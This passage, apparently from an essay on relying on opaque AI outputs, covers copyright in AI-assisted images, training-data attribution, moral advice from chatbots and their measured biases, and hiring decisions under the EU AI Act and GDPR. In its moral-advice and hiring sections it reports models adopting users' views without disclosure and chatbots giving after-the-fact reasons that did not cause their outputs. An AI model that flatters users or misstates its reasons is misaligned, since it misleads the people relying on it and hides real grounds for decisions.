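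The dispute is narrow. The Office offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the Midjourney image, and he declined. The filing also excludes newer models, released from early 2025, that let users edit a picture in ordinary language. A user might remove the human hand and keep the rest of the cat. If she made enough such changes, and they worked reliably, the argument that prompts don't control expression would be much weaker.

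### Where the courts stand

Myers (2026) described *Allen v. Perlmutter* as still pending on 25 November 2026, with both sides asking the judge to decide it without a trial. A ruling may not settle how much control is enough, because the judge could uphold the refusal by deferring to the Office's factual findings, as the Office argues the court should.

The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question either. In March 2026, it declined to hear an appeal by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as the author of an image and himself only as its owner. This leaves in place a ruling that a work needs a human author. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* explains that the ruling doesn't settle whether a person who uses AI as a tool can be that author, which Allen says he is.

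The Decoder also reports that a Munich court denied protection to AI-generated images because they were too generic and nobody had reworked them, but left open the possibility of protecting images made with substantial human input. In *Li v. Liu*, in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man's copyright in a portrait he had generated with Stable Diffusion. It treated his choice and adjustment of prompts and settings as his own intellectual contribution, whereas the US Copyright Office would treat the prompts as instructions.

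Copyright is also a poor guide to who deserves credit. Allen used his own judgement when he rejected thousands of Midjourney's images and chose one to exhibit. The Copyright Office doesn't dispute his effort or the picture's originality, but it holds that choosing an image is different from making it. The law professor Daniel Gervais compares such a user to someone who enters a gallery wanting a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one. People credit curators and editors with choosing well, but not with painting the picture or writing the book. Allen's original application named him as the sole author and did not mention AI. A caption saying that he selected and retouched an image from Midjourney would credit him for what he did without misleading anyone.

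### Works the maker cannot see

Such a caption would still leave out the artists whose work Midjourney was trained on. A painter who borrows a composition usually knows whose it is, so she can acknowledge the source or change the picture. Someone who uses a generator usually can't tell which works influenced the output. A songwriter can also borrow without realising it, by mistaking a half-remembered tune for her own, but she has some idea of what she has listened to, while a user may know almost nothing about a model's training data.

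Sometimes an output derives mainly from a single work. According to HHR Art Law's summary, *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025), the Copyright Office's later report on training found that some models produce "near exact replicas" of works they were trained on. A user who doesn't recognise the original could publish a replica in good faith. An image search might catch it, but the lack of a close match doesn't prove that a picture draws on no one else's work.

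Courts judge copyright claims largely by resemblance. In July 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed a freelance artist's claims that the publisher Hachette had used AI to derive book covers from his work. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers. That doesn't settle whether his art influenced them, since a picture can draw on works it doesn't closely resemble. A generated picture can also resemble a work the model never processed, because both follow the same tradition.

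Training-data attribution is research that tries to measure influence directly. In principle, researchers would remove one work from the training data, train the model again and see how much less likely the output became:

influence of a work = log p(output | all works) − log p(output | all works except this one)

Here p is the probability that the trained model produces the output. For diffusion models, researchers commonly use the error in the noise estimates instead. Retraining a large model once for every picture in its training data would take far too much computation, so they use approximations. One method calculates how each training picture would change the model's weights, then scores the picture by how much that change would raise the probability of the output.

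These scores can suggest where to look, but they are not reliable enough to divide credit among artists. On a small model, researchers can test a score by removing the work and retraining. On the largest models, that test is usually too expensive, and outsiders often lack both the weights and the training data. Even a perfectly accurate score could mislead. If a model learned a style from 500 very similar paintings, removing any one would change almost nothing, so each would score close to zero even though the output might have been impossible without the group.

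A maker who cares about this can avoid asking for a living artist's style, search for close matches before publishing, and choose a model whose training material she knows. The performers in Berlin who trained a sound model on their own voices knew whose voices it had learned from, even though they couldn't tell which recording had shaped a particular sound.

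## Taking moral advice from an opaque model

A person can judge a picture by looking at it, even if she can't trace where it came from, but she can't tell whether moral advice is right just by reading it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. He thought there was something wrong with relying on it, even if moral questions have objective answers and some people know them. People can now ask a chatbot such questions.

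Suppose a hospital nurse learns that a colleague gave a patient twice the prescribed dose of a painkiller. The colleague noticed the mistake himself and monitored the patient, who came to no harm. He asks her not to report it because he already has a warning on his file. She asks a chatbot whether she should report him, and it answers no.

### Why moral deference seems worse

If she had asked how long the painkiller stays in the body, relying on a well-tested source would be much like relying on a pharmacist. Many philosophers think moral questions are different, though they disagree about why.

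Alison Hills thinks the nurse would lack moral understanding (*Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, 2009). Moral testimony, someone's statement that an act is right or wrong, can give her a true belief about what to do, but she has to grasp the reasons to understand why it is true. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes this grasp as a set of abilities. Someone who understands that a moral claim p is true because of q can follow another person's explanation of p, explain it in her own words, and infer p from q and q from p. She can also make both inferences in similar cases, where the claim and the reason differ slightly.

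Perhaps the nurse should report the error (p) because two strengths of the painkiller come in nearly identical boxes, so someone else could easily confuse them (q). If she understands this, she can see that the case for reporting would be weaker if the pharmacy had already changed the boxes, which she couldn't see from the verdict alone. Like knowing how to swim, this kind of understanding usually takes practice, and one person can't simply hand it to another.

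Hills also thinks an action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to acts rightly, but not for the reasons that make the act right. Hills still thinks that trusting moral testimony is sometimes acceptable, though usually less than ideal, and that some people with poor judgement should do as others tell them.

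Sarah McGrath worries that moral expertise is hard to verify. Anyone can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather. But McGrath, quoted in Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), says that a person has no independent access to the moral facts, so she can check an adviser's answers to controversial questions only by doing her own moral reasoning. Howell replies that someone who judges one range of moral questions well could use those questions to test an adviser, then defer on questions outside that range. This may work with a person, but it is risky with a language model, which can do well at one task and badly at a similar one.

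Howell also distinguishes several kinds of deference, which he finds more troubling as they go down this table (the examples are new):

| Kind of deference | What the nurse might accept from the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Empirical | A claim that errors like this tend to recur unless someone reports them |
| Derivative | A ruling on whether her own value of loyalty or her own value of safety should win here |
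| Derivative, with ignorance | A verdict that applies her values, though she doesn't know which ones or how |
| Foundational | A value she didn't hold before, such as that loyalty to colleagues counts for nothing |

A bare "no" could come from a factual estimate, from her own values or from a value she would reject. Because the model is opaque, she can't tell which of these she would be deferring to if she accepted the answer.

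### The case for deferring

Sliwa argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. People take moral advice all the time, usually for good reasons. In one example, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more toward their wedding. They ask a friend because they stand to gain and don't trust themselves to be impartial. Others seek advice from someone with more practice at recognising unfairness or racism, as they might ask an experienced doctor to read an X-ray. Sliwa adds that further thought can do harm, because a person with a stake in the answer may talk herself out of good advice. The nurse has reason to worry about this because she likes her colleague.

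Sliwa thinks the cases that make moral deference look bad are troubling for other reasons. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know. A woman who takes all her hard decisions to her mother, so that she can blame her mother later, is avoiding responsibility. Someone who takes a friend's word that eating meat is wrong is relying on testimony about a controversial question, and an equally sensible friend might have said the opposite.

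In reply to McGrath, Sliwa points out that the nurse can't independently check her own moral judgement either, so the lack of a check is no reason to rely on her own judgement instead of an adviser's. She only needs some reason to believe that the adviser is reliable on this question. She might have seen the adviser judge well before, or someone she trusts might have recommended the adviser.

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further and argues that deference is sometimes a duty. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If the nurse would get such questions wrong 30 percent of the time and a senior colleague only 15 percent (both figures are invented), following the colleague's advice would halve that risk. A nurse who refused so that she could reach her own conclusion would be putting her moral development ahead of the people her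 mistake could hurt.

Enoch still finds moral deference fishy, and he traces this to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgement. A good nurse cares about the patient's safety and her colleague's livelihood, not just about doing whatever turns out to be right. He treats the unease as part of a wider discomfort with opaque evidence in morality, by which he presumably means evidence that an act is wrong that doesn't show why. A chatbot's bare "no" is opaque in this way, but a list of considerations isn't, even if nobody can explain how the network produced it.

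So the network's opacity doesn't block moral understanding. The abilities on Hills's list all concern the reasons for an act, not how the adviser arrived at them. If a chatbot gives the nurse a good reason and she grasps it, she understands as much as she would if a friend had given it.

Opacity is a bigger problem for the argument for accepting a verdict. Researchers can count the patients who recover after taking a drug, but nobody can count correct moral verdicts without first making moral judgements, so the nurse has less of the evidence that would normally make up for opacity. She may have watched a senior colleague deal with difficult situations for years. Sliwa also recommends asking an adviser "What makes you think so?" to find out whether the adviser has thought the problem through. A chatbot will reply fluently even if the reasons it gives had nothing to do with its verdict. Enoch's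 argument applies to chatbots only if someone can show that they are less likely to be wrong than the person asking.

### Judging the reasons instead of taking the verdict

The nurse asks the chatbot to explain. It replies that the patient was unharmed, that a report could get her colleague fired, and that it would damage trust within the team. She can now set the verdict aside and consider each reason.

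She knows that the patient was unharmed, but she can infer little from this about the next patient. Whether he would lose his job is a factual question, and she reads in the hospital's policy that errors staff notice themselves are handled as matters for training. The point about trust requires judgement, and she decides that people would trust one another less if they learned that the team had hidden a mistake. The three reasons now look weaker, and she no longer sees a good case for keeping quiet.

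None of this depended on whether those reasons caused the model's "no". A consideration can count for or against reporting wherever it came from, just as the model's account of adding 36 and 59 confirmed the sum even though it misdescribed how the model had added them.

But she has to judge the considerations herself. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, discuss people who receive testimony about moral reasons as well as verdicts. Tobias Steinig objects that passing on reasons is argument or instruction, not testimony. If the nurse sees why hiding mistakes erodes trust, the chatbot has given her an argument. If she merely accepts that this is an important reason, she is still deferring to the chatbot, but about a reason instead of a verdict.

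This approach is also limited because moral reasoning differs from addition. If every step of a sum is correct, so is the answer. But a moral decision depends on the balance of everything relevant, so a list of true and relevant considerations can still mislead if others are missing. The chatbot didn't mention the nearly identical boxes because the nurse hadn't told it about them. It also left out the patient's interest in knowing what happened, which it could have raised without more information. Readers are poor at noticing such gaps, as Park and colleagues found when they left premises out of moral arguments.

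The cause of an output therefore matters as evidence of what the output omits. If the chatbot listed reasons for silence because the nurse sounded reluctant to report a friend, it probably left out reasons to report, even if everything it wrote is true. This worry is realistic because the models that Gema and colleagues tested sometimes adopted a user's political preferences without saying so. The nurse can check for flattery as the tenant could, by asking again in new conversations, where she might describe the case as the patient's daughter would or remove words such as "friend" and "small mistake".

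The form of the question can also change the verdict. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked a range of models to predict or advise on people's decisions in realistic dilemmas. In their first study, they compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others set costs and benefits against moral rules. The models were more altruistic than people in the first group. In the second, they showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting.

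A second study, with 490 participants, found the same omission bias. Cheung and colleagues also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice even when the physical action stayed the same. People didn't have this bias. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in more natural dilemmas. Newer models may behave differently, but users can easily test for the problem.

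Reporting an error is an action and keeping quiet is an omission, so when the nurse asked "Should I report him?", omission bias and the bias towards answering "no" both favoured "no". If she asks "Should I keep this to myself?", omission bias favours "yes", but the bias towards "no" is unchanged. A model that answers "no" to both questions has given her contradictory advice.

An adviser that leans toward inaction is also more informative when it recommends action. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model advises silence in 80 percent of cases where the nurse should stay silent and in 70 percent of cases where she should report. If she starts out undecided, then by Bayes's rule, advice to stay silent should make her only about 53 percent confident that silence is right, while advice to report should make her 60 percent confident that she should report. She can't measure these rates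 without knowing the right answers, but she can give less weight to advice that matches a known bias.

Details about the people involved may also affect a model's advice. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas that mentioned protected attributes such as race or sex. They found significant biases in every model, and the preferences differed between models and between dilemmas. The nurse could change such details about her colleague and ask again to see whether the advice changes.

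### Experiments on moral advice

The best-known experiment on moral advice from a chatbot is reported in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel and his colleagues asked it in separate conversations whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers on each side.

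Each participant read one of these answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser, and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In both versions, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, someone can switch it to a track where it will kill one person. In the second, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents but analysed only the 767 who afterwards correctly identified both the adviser and the advice.

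In both versions of the problem, participants who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it than those who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority view. Knowing that the advice came from ChatGPT made almost no difference to its influence. Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice, but the judgements participants said they would have made also differed according to the advice they had read.

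Krügel and colleagues' results don't quite show, as they conclude, that ChatGPT corrupts its users' moral judgement. No group made the judgement without advice, so we can't tell whether advice made people's judgements better or worse. Every answer also came with arguments, so some participants may have changed their minds because they found an argument convincing, which isn't deference. But whatever persuaded them, their view depended on which answer the chatbot happened to generate. Sliwa raises the same problem for controversial questions with two friends who disagree, but here the conflicting advice comes from the same chatbot in two conversations.

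*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed up with two studies totalling 1,925 participants and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. Some decisions were harder to influence, especially those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of making wrong decisions were more likely to follow advice from either source, whether or not they trusted AI.

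Later studies asked whether people think the advice is good. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

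These ratings measure how expert the advice seems, and McGrath's problem applies to the raters as well. Style may account for some of the preference. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university students without knowing which was which. The raters thought GPT-4's were better. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to the language of the answers, as its title indicates.

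Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, dealt with some of these weaknesses. They used 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist" published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate so that the styles would be similar. People who rated one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. When people chose between the two without knowing the source, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time. The 17 raters with expertise in ethics, who were academics and clergy, chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but they were too few to rule out chance.

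In the main experiment, with 642 participants, the researchers varied what people knew before they chose between a human expert and AI:

| What participants saw | Chose the human |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI advice weakens once people see how good it is. But people who saw only the dilemma said whom they would rather get advice from, while the others said which advice was more useful. Someone can find the AI's text more useful and still prefer to talk to a person, so the difference in questions may explain part of the drop from 72.6 to 53.2 percent. The last two groups answered the same question, which makes the effect of hiding the source easier to interpret.

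They also suggest that people may trust language models more than older algorithms because the models state their reasoning, which gives the advice "a transparent basis". But the stated reasoning justifies the advice without explaining how the model reached it. Features unrelated to the reasons can also affect whether people follow the advice. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) cites evidence from health care that people are more willing to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations when it seems intelligent, and that its voice can make it seem so.

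### Advisers that answer and advisers that ask

Philosophers and computer scientists were designing artificial moral advisers well before ChatGPT. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) describes MedEthEx, an early program that gave verdicts on problems in medical ethics, such as what to do when a patient refuses treatment. An ethicist scored each possible response on four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and indicated which response was right overall. The program then looked for a rule that would reproduce her judgements and applied it to new cases.

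A rule of this kind is far easier to inspect than a language model, but this doesn't solve the problem of deference. MedEthEx needed one definite answer for each training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it predicted what one ethicist would advise, and a doctor who followed it would be deferring to that ethicist.

In 2018, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an adviser that would take a user's own moral principles, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fitted those principles. In Howell's terms, following its recommendation would be derivative deference. Such an adviser could help a person who knows what she values but lacks the time or impartiality to apply those values.

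The nurse values both loyalty and safety, but she may not know how to weigh them until she has thought about this case, so she can't enter the weights in advance. If the adviser were a language model, she also couldn't see whether it had applied her principles or just given the answer she seemed to want. She could test this by changing one of the principles and checking whether the verdict changes accordingly. But even an adviser that applied her values perfectly might not improve her own judgement. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks it is easier to use AI to act as if one had some special intelligence than to be truly enhanced by it.

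In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that would give the user a more active role. It would ask questions that lead her to examine her facts, her concepts and the consistency of her views, and leave the decision to her. Such an assistant might ask the nurse whether anyone else could make the same mistake. She would then remember the boxes, which she hadn't mentioned to the chatbot that gave a verdict. Unlike an answer to the user's first message, questions can bring out considerations that only she knows.

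Questions work less well for someone whose own judgement is the problem. The philosopher Karen Jones describes a man, Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it. Questions might only lead him back to his own blind spots, and he would do better to believe the women who tell him a remark was sexist. Sliwa's warning about reflection also applies, since a nurse who wants to protect a friend could answer every question in his favour. The choice of questions can also steer her. An assistant that asks three questions about her colleague's career and none about the patient leaves out the same considerations as a one-sided list of reasons.

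Both proposals rest on philosophical arguments, not tests of working systems. Krügel and colleagues similarly suggest that users ask a chatbot for alternative arguments, but they didn't test this. The closest evidence comes from Palod and colleagues' exam problems, where arguments for and against an answer seemed to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Those problems had known solutions, so the researchers could score the participants.

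Researchers could use Hills's list of abilities to test moral advisers without first agreeing on the right verdict. They could give some nurses a verdict, some a list of considerations and some only questions. Working alone, each nurse would then judge a similar case in which the pharmacy had already changed the boxes. Those who understood why the boxes mattered should see that the change weakens the case for reporting, even if they still disagree about whether to report.

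## Using opaque outputs in decisions about other people

If the nurse follows bad advice, her colleague may lose his job or a patient may be harmed, and neither of them agreed to let a chatbot influence her. The traveller who trusted a chatbot about a coach ticket risked only her own $50, so she could decide for herself whether checking was worth the trouble.

Suppose a manager uses a chatbot to decide which job applicants to interview. He would have to do the work of checking its output, while an applicant would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. If the chatbot rejects a good applicant, he can probably hire another good one, and he may never learn of the mistake. The rejected applicant has much more reason to check the output, but she never sees it.

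Robbins would keep opaque systems out of morally sensitive decisions. Many employers will still use them in hiring, which raises the question of what they owe the applicants they turn down.

### Explanations or evidence

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the fact that people have to deal with more powerful institutions that are hard to avoid. To be treated fairly, they need to be able to influence the rules, plan how to meet them, and contest mistakes. Vredenburgh calls these abilities, taken together, informed self-advocacy. A right also burdens whoever has to respect it, so she has to show that explanations protect these abilities better than the alternatives do, without making that burden too great.

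She defends a kind of explanation in which decision-makers state the general rules and the main reasons for them, and people get free expert help in using this information. It doesn't describe how a program turned one person's data into a result. In one of her examples, the Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with a program that spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half (the figures are invented). The program would assume she had earned $1,000 every fortnight and send her a debt notice. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the program had processed their own files.

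The main alternative to an individual explanation is evidence that the procedure is accurate and fair. Gathering this evidence can reveal patterns that an individual explanation would miss. Suppose an employer interviews 50 of 200 male applicants (25 percent) and 15 of 100 female applicants (15 percent). Women then get interviews at 0.6 times the rate of men. Under a rule of thumb used by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of discrimination. A woman could not discover this pattern from her own rejection letter, even if it gave good reasons.

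Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might be discriminatory and filed a complaint with the Commission. Someone without a lawyer in the family would probably have learned the score and done nothing, because it takes expertise to see what a test is meant to measure and whether it does. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know that a feature counted against them and why the employer considers it relevant.

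This is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that every rejected applicant is owed an explanation, and Vredenburgh doesn't claim that it does. She takes no position on how far the right extends into the labour market. She also treats one employer's decision as less serious than a refusal of credit, and she approves of US discrimination law, which requires an employer to justify its methods when there is a troubling statistical pattern. So in hiring, her view needs the evidence too. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) are more sceptical. In *No right to an explanation*, they argue that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. According to MINT's summary, they think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

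One rejection matters less if the next employer judges differently. But Behm faced a personality test everywhere he applied. If many employers rank applicants with the same few chatbots, which tend to give similar outputs, a model that ranks someone low for a bad reason could keep her out of one job after another. Treating each decision as minor would then be a mistake.

### One hundred and twenty applications

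A manager has 120 applications for an office administrator post. He asks a chatbot to summarise each one and rank them by four criteria: office experience, clear writing, spreadsheet skills and experience of dealing with the public. He reads the top ten applications and interviews five of the applicants. One of the rejected applicants came 34th.

| Step | What the manager doesn't know | How he could find out more |
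|---|---|---|
| The chatbot summarises an application | Whether the summary leaves out something important | Read the application |
| It applies his four criteria | How much each one counted, and whether anything else did | Change one detail of an application and repeat the ranking |
| It ranks all 120 people | Whether it would produce the same order again | Repeat the ranking with the applications in a different order |
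| He reads the top ten | Whether he would have chosen them without the ranking | Judge some applications before he sees the ranking |

A manager who uses a network's output to decide on an application may be ignorant of three things. He may not know what the application says, which he can remedy completely by reading it. He may not know how the network produced its output, because the network is opaque, and he can reduce that ignorance only by experiment. He also can't fully inspect his own mind.

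The second row is also a problem for Vredenburgh's proposal. The Australian program followed a rule that officials could state in one sentence. The manager can publish his four criteria, but these are instructions to the model, and he doesn't know how closely it followed them. Vredenburgh suggests that experts can approximate a complex system with a simpler one whose rules people can read, but she recognises that the simpler rules may be inaccurate. When the stakes are high and a decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to meet the rules. When a decision distributes a benefit, she allows more abstract explanations as long as applicants are equally well placed.

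### What the manager can honestly tell her

The applicant asks why she didn't get an interview. The manager pastes her application into the chatbot and asks for a polite explanation. It replies that the job requires advanced spreadsheet skills, which her application doesn't show. This is true, and it may be a good reason for rejecting her. But the chatbot wrote the explanation after the decision, to defend it, and might have written something equally plausible about any of the other 114 people he didn't interview.

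He can test whether spreadsheets made the difference by repeating the ranking with altered versions of her application. Because sampling is random, he runs each version 20 times, with these invented results:

| Version of her application | Times in the top ten |
|---|---|
| As she sent it | 1 of 20 |
| With an advanced spreadsheet course added | 3 of 20 |
| With a two-year gap in her work history filled | 14 of 20 |

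The gap in her work history mattered far more than her spreadsheet skills, although it wasn't among his criteria. If he sends her the chatbot's explanation anyway, she may pay for a spreadsheet course, apply again and do no better. Vredenburgh warns that a false explanation leads people to change their behaviour without getting closer to their goals. The chatbot's explanation would also hide the fact that the gap counted against her, which could be grounds for a discrimination claim if she had been ill or caring for a child.

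The manager can honestly write that he used an AI system to rank 120 applications by four criteria, interviewed people from the top ten, and didn't read her application. If he ran the tests, he can add that the gap in her work history seems to have lowered her rank. Most employers would be embarrassed to send such a letter, which is a reason to change the procedure rather than the letter.

He could also read her application now and compare it with those of the people he invited. If he is still willing to interview her, any reason he gives for refusing is his own reason for a new decision. If he has already filled the post, he is only looking for a way to defend the earlier one.

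In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) would put less weight on what caused the ranking. They argue that fairness and contestability are better served by "algorithmic justifiability", an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. Their argument has some merit, since the applicant can dispute the claim that the post needs advanced spreadsheet skills, or send proof that she has them, without knowing anything about the network.

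But a justification shows only that the employer could have rejected her for a good reason. If three of the top ten applicants also lack advanced spreadsheet skills, the employer did not apply the same standard to everyone, and she can't learn this from a justification that mentions only her. Whether a rejection is discriminatory also depends partly on what caused it. An employer who rejected someone because of her illness can't rebut the charge of discrimination by pointing to a real weakness in her application that played no part in the decision.

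### Who answers for the decision

The manager might say that he didn't reject her for the gap and had no idea that it counted. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that nobody may be responsible in cases like this. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can control and foresee it. A machine that learns from data develops behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator chose or can predict. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for it, so society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

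Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which the wrong person takes the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They received much of the blame, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying manually.

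Both could be right, because Matthias asks who deserves blame and Elish describes who gets it. An employer could buy a system that ranks job applications and give a manager an hour to review its ranking of 120 of them, which leaves 30 seconds for each. If he signs off on the results, he will look responsible for decisions he had no time to make.

The usual reply to Matthias is that people choose to rely on a system. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether anyone is responsible for such machines depends on the practices and arrangements people adopt, not on how complex the technology is. The manager couldn't have predicted that the applicant would come 34th. But he knew that he hadn't tested the ranking and wouldn't read most of the applications, and he can answer for going ahead anyway.

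This reply works well when the person who relied on the system had a choice. When he didn't, it directs attention to whoever allotted him the hour, because that person made the important decision. It works less well when everyone took reasonable care and an unforeseeable fault still caused harm. Even then, the employer can owe the applicant an explanation and another chance without deserving blame. All that remains of Matthias's gap is that nobody is to blame, and that matters less to the applicant than whether someone corrects the mistake.

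### What European law requires

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Three of the Act's articles deal directly with the manager's situation.

Under Article 13, the company that supplies the system (the provider) must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. A provider could meet most of these requirements with good testing and documentation, even if it couldn't trace how the system produced an individual ranking.

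Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Another article requires the employer to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. A manager whose company penalises him for departing from the ranking doesn't have that authority, even if his job description includes it.

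Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets the applicant require an organisation to explain clearly how it used an AI system in reaching a decision, and what the decision's "main elements" were. The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. To comply, the manager has to know what part the ranking played. He should keep the prompt, the output and a note of which applications he read, because an explanation that the chatbot composed afterwards would not show how he used the ranking or what the main elements of his decision were.

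In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act. It postponed the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems, including Articles 13 and 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt notes in its summary of the changes that recruitment is among the uses affected.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is still August 2026, so the applicant's right formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so an employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then.

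The Omnibus also keeps an exemption for older systems. If a provider puts a hiring system on the market before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies often replace language models, so disputes about what counts as a significant change seem likely. The provider of a general chatbot may not have intended it for recruitment. Under the Act, an organisation that uses such a system for a high-risk purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties, which the manager's employer might not expect.

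An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may help the applicant sooner. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached this result.

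The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't use either. The Court suggested that the company could tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the competing interests.

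The word "actually" excludes a justification invented afterwards. The Court asks for some information about what caused the result, but not so much detail that anyone would have to decode a network. The manager's experiment with altered applications provides roughly this kind of information. He would have to repeat it enough times to be confident of the pattern, and he could still miss a factor he never thought to change.

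The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case, the Court held that producing a score can count as such a decision if another party draws strongly on it. The rule may therefore cover a manager who always follows the ranking, but probably not one who weighs each application himself. Article 86 is not limited to solely automated decisions, so it could help applicants when a person made the final decision. According to an essay published by the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because it overlaps with the GDPR right and covers only certain high-risk uses. The consumer organisation BEUC insists that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which an answer such as "the AI system assisted our staff" would not do.

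### Whether human oversight works

The Act assumes that a competent person with the authority to overrule a system will catch at least some of its mistakes. Ben Green examined this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the requirement can make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposes that institutions justify using an algorithm, and show that their form of oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

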